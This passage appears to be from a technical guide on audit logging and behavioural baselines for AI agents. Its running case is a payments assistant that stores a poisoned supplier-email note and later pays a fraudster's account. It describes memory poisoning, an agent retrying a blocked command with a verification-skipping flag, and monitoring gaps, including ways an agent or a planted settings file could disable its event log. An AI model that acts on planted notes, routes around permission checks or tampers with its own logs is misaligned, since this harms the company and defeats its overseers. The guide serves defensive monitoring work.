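The simplest weighting is a good choice for such a log. It will label too many entries as external, and an assistant that reads supplier emails all day may have that label on most of its notes. But a log doesn't block anything, and a rule can narrow the results later by checking parents and account numbers, whereas no rule can restore a link that was never recorded. Speed isn't a problem either, since a signed write in MemLineage took about 0.2 milliseconds.

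### What OpenTelemetry covers

A team that invents all its own field names will find it hard to use standard monitoring products. OpenTelemetry publishes agreed names for operations and their fields, called semantic conventions. It records each operation, such as a model call or a search, as a span with a start and an end, and links the spans of one run into a trace.

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* listed eight operations, including `execute_tool` for tool calls and `retrieval` for searches, but none specific to memory. OpenTelemetry's list of fields, *Gen AI*, shows that a retrieval span can include the query and each result's identifier and relevance score. These fields cover part of a memory read, but the list has no field for a memory entry's version or origin, or for whether the entry reached the model.

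The Mem0 draft shows how contributors proposed to add memory. It uses the operations `search_memory`, `update_memory` and `delete_memory`. After reviewers asked for a smaller proposal, five fields remained:

- the store's identifier
- the entry's identifier
- the entry's content
- the search query
- the number of results

The draft leaves several other fields for later, including the expiry date, the similarity threshold and the agent's identifier on memory spans. It also uses `update_memory` both for adding new entries and for changing old ones, so an investigator can't tell the two apart by the operation name, though they usually need to.

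Published accounts disagree about whether the conventions are finished. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on 22 June that the project had stabilised them that month. The dedicated repository to which OpenTelemetry moved this work suggests otherwise. On 7 June, its front page listed no releases and had only "TODO" in place of the schema's address. In August, TrueFoundry, a software vendor, wrote that the repository defines memory operations but still marks the conventions as a whole as "Development". Shah also presents the field `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although OpenTelemetry lists it as deprecated.

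The conventions include memory operations, but their names and fields may still change, so the claim of stability is wrong on this evidence. A team can use the standard names where they fit, put fields such as `origin` and `in_input` under its own prefix, and keep the mapping between the two in one place. It should also take the names from the new repository, since OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says the project no longer maintains the old page.

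Updating the monitoring library may not be enough to get new fields. Under the April conventions, existing libraries should keep producing their old format by default and offer the newest one through a setting. Someone has to turn on that setting and check that memory events appear.

### Full text, hashes or references

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves out the model's input messages unless a team asks for them, warns that they probably contain personal data and lets libraries shorten them. nagkumar91's draft also makes memory content and search queries optional. Logs from a default installation could therefore show that the assistant read a note without showing what the note contained. TrueFoundry describes content capture as a data-governance decision, but that decision also determines which investigations will be possible.

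If the log contains the full text of each note, an investigator can read a note that someone has since deleted and search for others that mention the same account. But the log then holds a second copy of names, bank details and anything else suppliers write, often in a system that more people can open. When a person asks the company to delete their data, the company has to find those copies as well.

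A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a note's text. Matching hashes show that two events involved the same wording, and nobody can read the note from its hash. But changing one character produces a different hash, so hashes can't reveal a reworded copy. Ordinary hashes also protect short, predictable values poorly. Bank account numbers, for example, follow a fixed format, so someone with access to the log could hash likely numbers until one matched. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the secret key stays out of the log.

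A reference points to a copy of the text in a separate, restricted store, so the company can control access and delete the text in one place. The copy must be of the exact version, since a link to the live entry would show its current wording. Once the company deletes the copy, the investigator has only the hash.

For the payments assistant, a sensible compromise is to log a reference to the note, a keyed hash of the note, and a separate keyed hash of each account number in it. A rule can then compare the account in a note with those in a payment and the supplier records, without access to the note's text. The software should put account numbers into a standard form before hashing them, because a stray space would change the hash. If it shortens long notes before logging them, it should hash the full note first.

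### The records for 3 March and 24 March

The assistant saved the March note through a tool call while processing the supplier mailbox. The identifiers are invented, and `k1` marks a keyed hash.

```
event:           write
time:            3 March, 10:14:07
run_id:          run-0303-4471
agent:           payments-assistant, version 12
user:            supplier mailbox (automatic run)
store_id:        supplier-notes
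entry_id:        note-8812
version:         1
content_hash:    k1:5e1c90
content_ref:     restricted copy of note-8812, version 1
written_by:      agent, through the save_note tool
transformation:  summarised
origin:          external
sources:         email msg-20931
parents:         none
values:          account k1:c07a42; approval claimed
```

The `written_by` field names the agent, while `origin` shows that the content came from outside. A log with a single "source" field might record only the agent, which would make the note look like the agent's own work.

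Three weeks later, the framework searches the store before the first model call of the run that makes the payment:

```
event:           read
time:            24 March, 09:02:31
run_id:          run-0324-1186
agent:           payments-assistant, version 12
user:            clerk-17
store_id:        supplier-notes
read_path:       framework
query:           "supplier 204 invoice due"
limit:           3
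model_call:      1
results:
  - rank 1: note-8812, version 1, score 0.91
    content_hash k1:5e1c90, origin external, in_input yes
  - rank 2: note-6120, version 3, score 0.84
    content_hash k1:a93b17, origin trusted tool, in_input yes
  - rank 3: note-7035, version 1, score 0.58
    content_hash k1:08fd6e, origin user, in_input no
```

The matching version and hash show that the model received exactly the text the assistant stored on 3 March. The framework left out the third result because its score was too low. These records show only that the note was in the input.

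Searching the other read records for `note-8812` returns every run whose input contained the note. The team can check those runs first for further payments to the same account.

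## Logging tool calls and authorization outcomes

The read record of 24 March shows that the false note was in the model's input when the run began. To connect the note to a payment, an investigator also needs a record of what the assistant did next and a record of who or what allowed it. Both are needed because a payment that passes a permission check can still fail, and a refused payment may appear only in the record of the check.

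### The tool-call record

The software that runs a tool should write one record for every call, because the model's own account of what it did may be wrong.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `tool_call_id`, `time` | A unique identifier for the call, and when it started |
| `run_id`, `model_call`, `parent_call` | The run, the step at which the model requested the call, and the call that started this agent if another agent did |
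| `user`, `agent` | The person the run serves, and the agent's name and version |
| `model_requested`, `model_used` | The model the framework asked for, and the one that answered |
| `temperature`, `top_p`, `seed` | The sampling settings |
| `tool` | The tool's name and version |
| `arguments`, `arguments_hash` | The arguments with secrets removed, and a keyed hash of the full set |
| `memory_in_input` | The memory entries, with versions, in the input that led to the call |
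| `decision_id` | The matching authorization record |
| `status`, `error`, `duration` | Whether the call succeeded, how it failed, and how long it took |
| `result_hash`, `result_ref` | A keyed hash of the output, and a reference to a restricted copy |
| `effect_ref` | The identifier that the outside system gave to the result, such as a payment number |

OpenTelemetry has standard names for fields that record the agent's version, the sampling settings, the model requested and the model that responded. The two models can differ. In OpenTelemetry's examples, a request to `gpt-4` gets an answer from `gpt-4-0613`. A team that logs only the requested model could miss a change in the model that responds.

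Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Top_p limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability. A seed makes a repeated request more likely, but not certain, to return the same result. If someone raises the temperature, the agent's runs may start to differ more from one another, and the change could look like an attack if the log doesn't record these settings.

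The memory field has to describe the model's input at the step that produced the tool call. If a note enters at the first model call, the framework may have trimmed it by the third.

### The authorization record

The component that checks permissions writes another record before the tool runs.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `decision_id`, `time`, `run_id`, `tool_call_id` | The decision, and the run and call it concerns |
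| `identity` | The account or credential that the tool will use |
| `acting_for` | The person or agent who asked, with every step if agents delegate to one another |
| `permission_requested` | What this call needs |
| `permission_held` | What the identity may do in general |
| `rule` | The rule that settled the matter, and its version |
| `outcome` | Allowed, denied, sent to a person, or approved |
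| `decided_by` | A person, a stored setting, the agent's configuration or an automated reviewer |
| `approver`, `approval_ref` | Who approved, and the original approval if this call reuses an older one |
| `reason` | Why the check reached this outcome, including any failure of the check itself |
| `arguments_hash` | A keyed hash of the arguments that the check saw |

The payments assistant uses its own service account, so a log with a single "user" field would identify either that account or the clerk. The investigator needs both, to find out what else the account did and to ask the clerk what she requested.

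An agent usually holds broader permissions than it requests for a given call. For example, the assistant is allowed to pay any account up to 5,000 euros, but a particular call only needs to pay one invoice. Logging both the permission held and the permission requested shows how much of the agent's authority its work never requires.

"Approved" is often misread, so the `decided_by` field shows whether a person reviewed a payment or had ticked "don't ask again" back in January. If they had ticked the box, the record should point to the January approval so that an investigator can see what they agreed to.

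Some software already produces much of this. The ai-tool-guard library checks tool calls, and its documentation, *Decision Records*, describes a record for every evaluation, whether the verdict is to allow, deny or require approval. Each record includes the rules that matched, the reason for the verdict and how long the evaluation took.

### Why both denials and automatic approvals belong in the log

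A denied call never runs, so outside systems have nothing to record, and the agent's log may hold the only evidence of the attempt. Denials also explain later calls. In an article about the automatic permission checks in Claude Code, Anthropic gives the example of an agent whose deploy command failed a pre-check. The agent tried again with a flag that skips verification, and the permission system blocked the second attempt. If the log omitted the failed first call, the second could look like an ordinary choice of options.

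Automatic approvals are worth logging despite their volume. Claude Code's standing rules allow most actions before they reach its classifier, a model that judges riskier calls, so a log of only the classifier's and people's decisions would omit most of what the agent does. The payment of 24 March was approved automatically, as are the thousands of harmless payments a team would compare it with.

The decision and its effect also need separate events, because they can come apart in several ways:

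- The check allows the call, but the tool fails.
- A person approves the call after the run has already ended, so the tool never runs.
- Something changes the arguments between the check and the call. Claude Code permits this deliberately, since a permission decision may rewrite a tool's input.
- The payment succeeds but the reply gets lost. The tool reports a timeout and the agent pays again.

A team can tell whether the arguments changed by comparing the `arguments_hash` in the two records. To settle the last case, it needs the payment service's own record. Claude Code makes the same separation in its hooks, which are pieces of the customer's code that run at fixed points. Anthropic lists different hook events for the moment before a call, a permission request, a denial by the classifier, a success and a failure.

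### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code can send metrics, events and traces to a system the customer chooses, using OpenTelemetry's protocol. The export is off until someone enables it. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes the events, and these five matter most for reconstructing an action:

| Event | Recorded by default | Needs another setting |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | Length of the prompt | Text of the prompt |
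| `api_request` | Model, duration, token counts, cost | Complete request, in a separate event |
| `tool_decision` | Tool, accept or reject, source of the decision | Command or other parameters |
| `tool_result` | Success, duration, type of error, size of input and output | Arguments and full error message |
| `permission_mode_changed` | Old mode, new mode and usually the trigger | |

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to run a project's tests. The prompt, the requests to the model, the permission decision and the tool result all carry the same `prompt.id`. The decision and the result also share a `tool_use_id`. An analyst can therefore use one query to trace the test command back to the prompt, and another to find every command that resulted from the prompt.

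Host monitoring, which records the programs and files on a computer, would show the test command running under the developer's account, just as if she had typed it. Claude Code's events add the prompt that led to the command and the source of the permission. They also include rejected calls, which host monitoring misses because they never start a process.

In an article on the software company Elastic's site, Spencer Niemi describes a pipeline that sends these events to a security team's log system. He summarises `tool_decision` as showing whether the system or the user approved a call, though its values are harder to interpret than this suggests.

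The source `config` covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, command-line flags, the current permission mode and tools that are safe by nature. The event doesn't indicate which one applied. `config` also appears when the permission request fails, for instance because the component that should answer it returns an invalid result.

The value `user_permanent` is more misleading. In an interactive session, it appears once, when a person chooses not to be asked again, and later calls under the saved rule appear as `config`. In sessions that another program starts, those later calls also appear as `user_permanent`, so for an unattended agent the value doesn't show that anyone looked at the call.

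Cowork, an Anthropic agent that runs in the company's desktop app, exports more detail on automatic decisions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Cowork's events still list `config` as the source when a classifier decides, but a separate field records the verdict. Two of the four verdicts mean that the check gave no usable answer or couldn't finish. Cowork denies the call in both cases, so an analyst who counts every denial as a dangerous request would include failed checks in the total.

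OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, identifies approvals by an automated reviewer in the source field itself. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) changed the logging to record these approvals as `automated_reviewer`, while `user` and `config` keep their meanings. This design is better for the authorization record because nobody has to remember to check a second field.

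Claude Code's export has other gaps for someone investigating memory:

- **Arguments and tool names.** By default, calls to tools that the customer has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools, all appear under the name `mcp_tool`. A payment and a calendar lookup would look alike.
- **Results.** The result event contains the output's size but not the output or a hash of it. Traces, which are still in beta, can include the output of some tools when a call returns without an error. Tool output also appears in the complete requests to the model, if a team logs those, because they contain the conversation history.
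- **Identity.** With a direct API key, events carry only a session identifier and an installation identifier. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, an earlier edition of the same reference, explains that the latter is a random value in a file, and that deleting the file produces a new one.
- **Memory.** Claude Code exports an event when it summarises a long conversation, but Anthropic lists none for loading the notes kept between sessions. The text of those notes would appear in the complete requests.

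When an application serves many people from one deployment, the events identify the application's credential rather than the end user, so the developer must attach the end user's identity to each call, according to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*.

Default settings also change, which makes older guides unreliable. Niemi's article describes Cowork as including full details automatically, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it sends only metadata unless an administrator chooses otherwise. A team that followed the article today would probably find the argument fields empty.

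### Joining agent records with other logs

An agent's log can be incomplete because of a fault, a wrong setting or an attacker. Other systems record some of the same actions independently:

| Log | How to join it to the agent's records | What it shows when the agent's record is missing | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Trace identifier, or machine, command and time | Programs that ran and files that changed | Denied calls, or the prompt behind a command |
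| Network | Machine, destination and time | Connections to unexpected addresses, and the amount of data | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Cloud audit | Credential and request identifier | Use of the agent's credential, even from another machine | The person the agent acted for, unless the caller passes it on |
| Payment service | `tool_call_id`, sent as the payment reference | Every payment that the service accepted | Why the agent chose that account |

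It is safest to join agent logs and host logs on a shared identifier. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes a trace identifier to the shell commands it runs, and a program that reads it can attach its own spans to the same trace. Most commands don't read the identifier, so a team usually has to match them by machine, command line and time. Elastic's integration reference, *Claude Code*, assigns `tool_result` events to the category `process`. Host logs can use that category too, so one query can search both.

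Each agent should have its own cloud credential. If the payments assistant shared an account with a nightly accounting script, their actions would be indistinguishable in the cloud provider's log. When the cloud platform lets callers name temporary sessions, the run identifier is a good name to use.

Joining logs can also test whether the record of decisions is complete. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* that Codex's decision events let an organisation prove that no shell command ran in production without a matching rule or human approval. The events can show this only for commands that reached the log. To prove it for all commands, a team would have to match every command that the host recorded under the agent's process to a decision event. Any command without one is either a logging fault or an action outside the permission system.

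An audit log from the agent's vendor may not record tool calls. *The Three Questions Every AI Telemetry Claim Should Survive*, a blog post by Kovrr, a company that reports on AI governance, describes an independent examination of GitHub Copilot's audit log that found no local tool calls, prompts or responses.

### Putting events in order

Clocks on different machines disagree, and a difference of one second can make a payment appear to precede its approval. A team should synchronise the clocks and log both when each event happened and when the log system received it. A large or changing gap between these times suggests a wrong clock or delayed delivery.

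Counters help order events within one process. Claude Code numbers its events, but the numbering restarts when a new process resumes an old session, so a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the number only to break ties. Across machines, explicit links between records are more dependable than timestamps or counters. If a tool result refers to its authorization decision, the decision came first, even if the timestamps show the reverse order.

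### Keeping the agent out of its own log

An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence of its actions, either because of a planted instruction or by accident while tidying files. A useful test of a log's integrity, from Kovrr's post, is whether the party that writes it has a motive to omit something.

The program surrounding the model writes Claude Code's events, rather than the model itself. But that program runs on the developer's machine, where an agent with shell access may be able to change its settings. Administrators can set the export destination centrally, and Claude Code then ignores any conflicting address set by a developer. They have to lock the on-off switch separately, or else a developer or a settings file in a code repository can disable the event log. An attacker who contributes such a file to a repository the agent works on could turn off the log before the agent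 does anything.

Claude Code doesn't pass the export settings to the commands it runs, which keeps the log system's address and password out of their environment. A command may still find the password if it can read the file that holds it. The credential for sending events should therefore only allow adding new ones, and only an account that no agent can use should be able to delete them.

Vaughan recommends sending the events to storage that prevents changes, such as Amazon's S3 with its Object Lock feature, and calls the result a tamper-proof trail of every action the agent attempted. Such storage protects only the events that reach it, and two ordinary faults can stop events from leaving the machine. Claude Code sends events in batches, every five seconds by default, and loses any that are waiting if something kills the process. Anthropic notes that if the log system is unreachable, the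 agent carries on normally and Claude Code drops the events, showing no error in the application unless someone turns on a diagnostic setting.

That default suits a coding assistant, where a network fault shouldn't stop a developer's work. But a payment tool is safer if it stores the authorization record first and refuses to pay when that fails. Comparing the payment service's list of payments with the tool-call log each day will then show whether any payment went through without a record.

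### Sampling

Systems that handle heavy traffic often keep only a sample of their traces. Kovrr's *OTel Report 2026* (2026) notes that Dapper, the Google system that modern tracing descends from, kept one trace in 1,024. That rate works for finding a slow server, since the problem recurs and a later sample will catch it, but it would lose 99.9% of the records showing who authorized an action.

Memory makes the loss worse because an investigation needs records from two different runs. If a system keeps each run with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps both the run that stored a note and the run that used it is

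P(both) = p × p = p²

Vaughan suggests a 10% sample for routine monitoring. If a team applied that rate to its only copy of the logs, it would have records of both halves of an attack like the one in March in 1% of cases. At Dapper's rate, the chance would be about one in a million.

Some systems wait until a run ends and keep its log only if the run was unusual. This also fails for the run of 3 March, in which the agent read an email, saved a note and finished without an error, because nothing showed that the log was worth keeping until three weeks later.

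Full logging takes relatively little storage. If the payments assistant makes three tool calls per run, its 10,000 daily runs produce 30,000 calls and 60,000 records. At an assumed two kilobytes each, that is 120 megabytes a day, or about 44 gigabytes a year. Prompts and outputs make up most of a trace, and a team can sample them or delete them sooner. Similarly, Bindplane, which sells software for handling log data, says that in its own monitoring of Claude it sends complete traces to an encrypted archive and a smaller set of data to its daily dashboards.

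### Secrets and retention

Tool arguments can contain passwords, access keys and bank details, and turning on argument logging in Claude Code copies them to the log system. Claude Code shortens long values in one field, `tool_input`, but sends shell commands in full in another, so a key on a command line still reaches the logs.

Removing secrets by field name is fragile. A recent version of Claude Code began to send the text of each prompt in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a filter that deletes only `prompt` now lets the whole text through in `prompt_text`. It is safer for the logger to keep only an approved list of fields for each tool. For a payment, those would be the invoice number, the amount, the currency and a keyed hash of the account.

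The retention period depends on how long a memory entry can lie unused and how long the company then takes to notice the damage. Bindplane mentions 30 days as a starting point for its archive, and Claude Code by default deletes its local session transcripts after 30 days. With that limit, the record of the note saved on 3 March would disappear on 2 April, nine days after the payment and possibly before the real supplier had sent a reminder.

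A note can influence the agent for as long as it stays in memory, so the company should keep the record of the note's creation until the note is deleted, plus the time in which it would expect to discover a loss. It can keep tool-call and authorization records for a fixed period after the event, perhaps a year, and the restricted copies of full text for a shorter one.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise.

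*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Paying supplier invoices isn't on the high-risk list, so the payments assistant probably falls outside these duties, though accounting and data protection rules still govern its records.

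### The records for the payment

On 24 March, the permission check writes its record 13 seconds after the framework reads the note. As before, the identifiers are invented and `k1` marks a keyed hash.

```
event:                 authorization
decision_id:           auth-55019
time:                  24 March, 09:02:44.120
run_id:                run-0324-1186
tool_call_id:          call-1186-3
identity:              service account payments-assistant
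acting_for:            clerk-17
permission_requested:  pay 4,180 euros to account k1:c07a42
permission_held:       pay any account, up to 5,000 euros
rule:                  payment-limit, version 7
outcome:               allowed
decided_by:            agent configuration
approver:              none
reason:                amount within limit
arguments_hash:        k1:77d0be
```

The payment tool then runs and writes the tool-call record:

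```
event:            tool_call
tool_call_id:     call-1186-3
time:             24 March, 09:02:44.150
run_id:           run-0324-1186
model_call:       3
user:             clerk-17
agent:            payments-assistant, version 12
model_requested:  model-a
model_used:       model-a, build 0211
temperature:      0.2
top_p:            1.0
seed:             none
tool:             make_payment, version 4
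arguments:        invoice inv-7730, 4,180 euros, account k1:c07a42
arguments_hash:   k1:77d0be
memory_in_input:  note-8812 version 1, note-6120 version 3
decision_id:      auth-55019
status:           success
duration:         640 ms
result_hash:      k1:e29f13
effect_ref:       pay-90417
```

The last record comes from the payment service. The company replaces the account number with its keyed hash when it imports the record.

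```
payment:           pay-90417
time:              24 March, 09:02:44.610 (payment service's clock)
client_reference:  call-1186-3
credential:        payments-assistant
amount:            4,180 euros
account:           k1:c07a42
status:            accepted
```

The matching hashes show that the tool received the arguments the check had allowed, and the payment service confirms that the money went to that account.

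The account hash also matches the one in the record of the March note. If the company logs changes to its supplier records the same way, an investigator can search for the approval cited in the note and will find that nobody gave it.

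## Measuring how much the agent varies when nothing is wrong

The logs record what the payments assistant did on 24 March, but not whether any of it was unusual. To judge that, a team needs a baseline, a measured description of how the agent behaves when nothing is wrong. Harmless runs differ for several reasons, and a team that doesn't separate those reasons can't tell whether a change comes from the model, the servers or a new note in memory.

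### Why harmless runs differ

The most familiar cause of this variation is random sampling. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models the same 20 questions five times each at different temperatures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.7 distinct action sequences per question at temperature 0.7 and 1.0 at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.3 at 0.7 and still averaged 2.3 at temperature zero.

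Some of the remaining variation comes from the servers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why a model's output can vary even at temperature zero. A server processes several people's requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The batch size changes with the server's load, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers and occasionally a different token. The lab sent a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for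 the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

When the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change also slowed the model down, and a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't make this change and has to measure the variation instead. It should measure at both busy and quiet hours, since outputs may vary less on an idle server than under live traffic.

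Tool results also change when someone pays an invoice, a new email appears in a search, or a service times out. Providers release new model builds, and developers edit the standing instructions.

Memory is different because the agent's own runs change it. After 3 March, any run that retrieved the false note started from a different state than before. Mehta's statistics assume that repeated runs are independent. Mehta notes that a shared database modified by earlier runs would break this assumption, so a memory store would break it too.

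A team can estimate each source by changing one thing at a time:

| Source | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Repeat one request at the normal temperature, with recorded tool results and the same copy of memory |
| Server numerics | Do the same at temperature zero, at quiet and busy hours |
| Tool results | Replace the recorded results with live ones |
| Model or prompt update | Run the same requests before and after the update |
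| Memory | Repeat one request with copies of memory from different dates |

The first test also picks up numerical differences, and the second shows roughly how large they are.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) separates two of these effects in a study of agents that analyse financial data. For the three stronger models tested, repeated runs on the same data accounted for 26% to 46% of the variance in a single decision, depending on the model. Differences between the data samples accounted for the rest. A team that ran each request only once could not separate the two effects.

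If a language model scores the runs, its inconsistency should be measured separately. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that the success rate of an agent using GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points across three complete repeats. When the judge scored the same set of GPT-5.4 runs three times, without the agent running again, the standard deviation was still 0.95 points.

### What repeated runs have shown

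Early evidence that agents vary between runs came from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks published in 2024. According to Mehta, GPT-4o passed 60% of the tasks when it had one attempt, but only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts.

Mehta's main experiment measured variation in the models' actions as well as their answers. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for documents, open them and give an answer. Over the ten runs of a question, the models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences. On questions where a model used at most two sequences, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% where it used four or more. Part of this gap arose because harder questions produce both more variation and more errors.

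A consistent agent can still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had followed at most two sequences on 61% of the questions it got wrong. A poisoned note could similarly lead the assistant to pay the same wrong account every time.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied tool calls with structured arguments, which are closer to the payments assistant's work. The 19 tasks included email searches, scheduling, calculations and deliberately vague requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call." Six models ran each task ten times at temperature 1.0, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

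Tool-sequence similarity (TSS) measures whether the runs use the same tools in the same order. For N runs of one task,

TSS = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ [1 − EditDist(sⱼ, sₖ) / max(|sⱼ|, |sₖ|)]

where the sum covers every pair of runs j and k, and s is a run's list of tool names. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer list keeps the result between 0 and 1.

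Argument consistency (AC) compares the details of the calls:

AC = 1 / |S| × Σ |fⱼ,ᵢ ∩ fₖ,ᵢ| / |fⱼ,ᵢ ∪ fₖ,ᵢ|

Here f is the set of argument name-value pairs in a run's call at step i, and S contains every comparison in which both runs reach that step. The result of each comparison is the number of name-value pairs that appear in both calls divided by the number that appear in at least one.

The average score was 0.87 for tool order (TSS) and 0.69 for arguments (AC). Vague requests lowered these to 0.79 and 0.52. The final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time.

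### The similarity formula by hand

Suppose the payments assistant handles the same request three times. In two runs it looks up the invoice, recalls a note through a tool call and pays. In the other it skips the recall:

- Run A: lookup, recall, pay
- Run B: lookup, recall, pay
- Run C: lookup, pay

A and B are identical, so their similarity is 1. Turning A into C takes one deletion and the longer list has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. B and C give the same result. The mean of 1, 0.67 and 0.67 is 0.78.

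Argument consistency also falls in this example, even if every lookup, recall and payment uses the same arguments in each run. The formula compares calls by position, so it compares A's recall with C's payment and scores the comparison 0. A and B give three comparisons, and the other two pairs give two each. Five of the seven score 1, so argument consistency is 5/7, or about 0.71. Because of this flaw, which Yagubyan acknowledges, the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 isn't entirely due to arguments. A team that builds its own measure should match calls by tool name before comparing their arguments.

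### How far the results apply to current agents

Yagubyan worked alone and used only three or four tasks in each category. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, have long had successors. The simulated tools probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be with live data.

Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could compare only the first two tool calls with those of a reference run. The 60% figure is weak support for this, because even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge. The figure also seems to depend on the model. In Mehta's experiment, runs diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions with Llama 3.1 70B, but on only 4–6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In the March example, the payment is the third call, so a monitor that checked only the first two would miss it.

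In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They measured how much tool order varied between runs with the same edit-distance formula, and also compared the mix of actions regardless of order.

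Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports consistency scores of 0.58 to 0.78 for order and 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix. Order was less consistent than in Yagubyan's study, despite the lower temperature. The tasks are the most likely reason, because one of the two benchmarks required open-ended web research. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so upgrading to a more capable model may increase the variation.

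The available figures for models from the autumn of 2026 describe variation in results, not in tool calls. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) scored coding agents on repeated attempts at the same tasks. The standard deviation within a task averaged 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Fable's overall benchmark score was the most stable, because its variations on individual tasks cancelled out. An average over all of an agent's work can hide variation in the same way.

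Alerts should compare runs by their tool calls rather than their text. The mix of tools an agent calls tends to vary less than their order, and in Yagubyan's study the order varied less than the arguments. The wording of the final message is nearly useless as a signal. Token use isn't much better, since the tracker's figures imply that cost and effort typically vary by roughly 20–40% of their average between runs of the same task.

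### A fraudulent payment with a normal tool order

On 24 March, the assistant finds the invoice, looks up the supplier's account and pays. This run differs from a harmless run of the same request only in the account number, which is wrong, so the tool-sequence similarity between the two runs is exactly 1.

Argument consistency barely drops either. The payment has four logged arguments (invoice, amount, currency and account), and three of them match. The two payment calls contain five different name-value pairs between them, so the payment step scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the calls in the first two steps are identical across the runs, the average over the three steps is 0.87. That is well above the 0.69 that Yagubyan measured between ordinary runs, so by this measure the run with the theft looks more normal than a typical harmless one.

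Yagubyan calls variation in arguments "benign" because it didn't predict whether a run was correct (r = 0.12). That label is reasonable when a search uses "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. But the correlation averages over many kinds of arguments, and no attacker was trying to change an argument that mattered. In the customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues tested, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

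A baseline needs to measure variation separately for each important argument. Search terms and message texts can vary freely, but the account number should be the same in every harmless repeat of the same invoice payment. One different account number matters more than ten differently worded searches. If harmless repeats produce different account numbers, the team has found a fault in the assistant that occurs without an attacker.

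### Grouping the runs

A baseline should compare like with like, which means grouping runs by task, agent version and memory state.

The task is what the agent has to do, such as paying an invoice or updating a supplier's address. Clear requests ("pay invoice inv-7730") should be in a different group from vague ones ("sort out this supplier"), because Yagubyan's agents were much less consistent on vague requests. Each group should include several phrasings of the request, because Rabanser and colleagues found that some models are sensitive to harmless rewording.

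The agent version includes the model's name, the model build that responded, the standing instructions, the tools and the sampling settings. Mehta found that one provider's interface for Gemini 3 Pro didn't fully apply the temperature setting until the request also set top_p below 1. Before that change, more than 99% of runs had identical action sequences. Afterwards, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences per question.

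Memory state is the hardest to group, because the store changes constantly and an exact match would leave almost every run in a group of its own. A few broad groups work better:

- No memory entry reached the model.
- All entries in the input came from trusted sources.
- At least one entry came from an outside source.

The read records already contain the `in_input` and `origin` fields needed for this. If the last group is very large, the team can split it by whether the supplier is new, since new suppliers may be more exposed to poisoning.

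Splitting runs into too many groups leaves too few in each. A team that tests 20 tasks in three memory states, repeating each combination 30 times, needs 1,800 runs for a single agent version. It makes sense to start with the tasks that move money or change access rights.

### Collecting enough harmless runs

A team needs both controlled repeats and live runs because they measure different things. For each controlled repeat, the team connects the agent to a test payment service and restores the same copy of memory, since a note saved in one repeat could otherwise affect the next. Live runs show the real range of requests and tool results, but the team can't assume that those runs are harmless.

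Before adding a live run to the baseline, the team should check it against facts outside the agent's memory, such as the supplier records. The payment of 24 March would fail that check. If it went into the baseline unchecked, paying the thief's account would count as normal behaviour for the assistant.

Ten repeats give only a rough estimate of the agent's normal variation. When Yagubyan split the ten runs of each task into halves, the similarity scores from the two halves correlated at only 0.66. Yagubyan recommends at least 30 runs.

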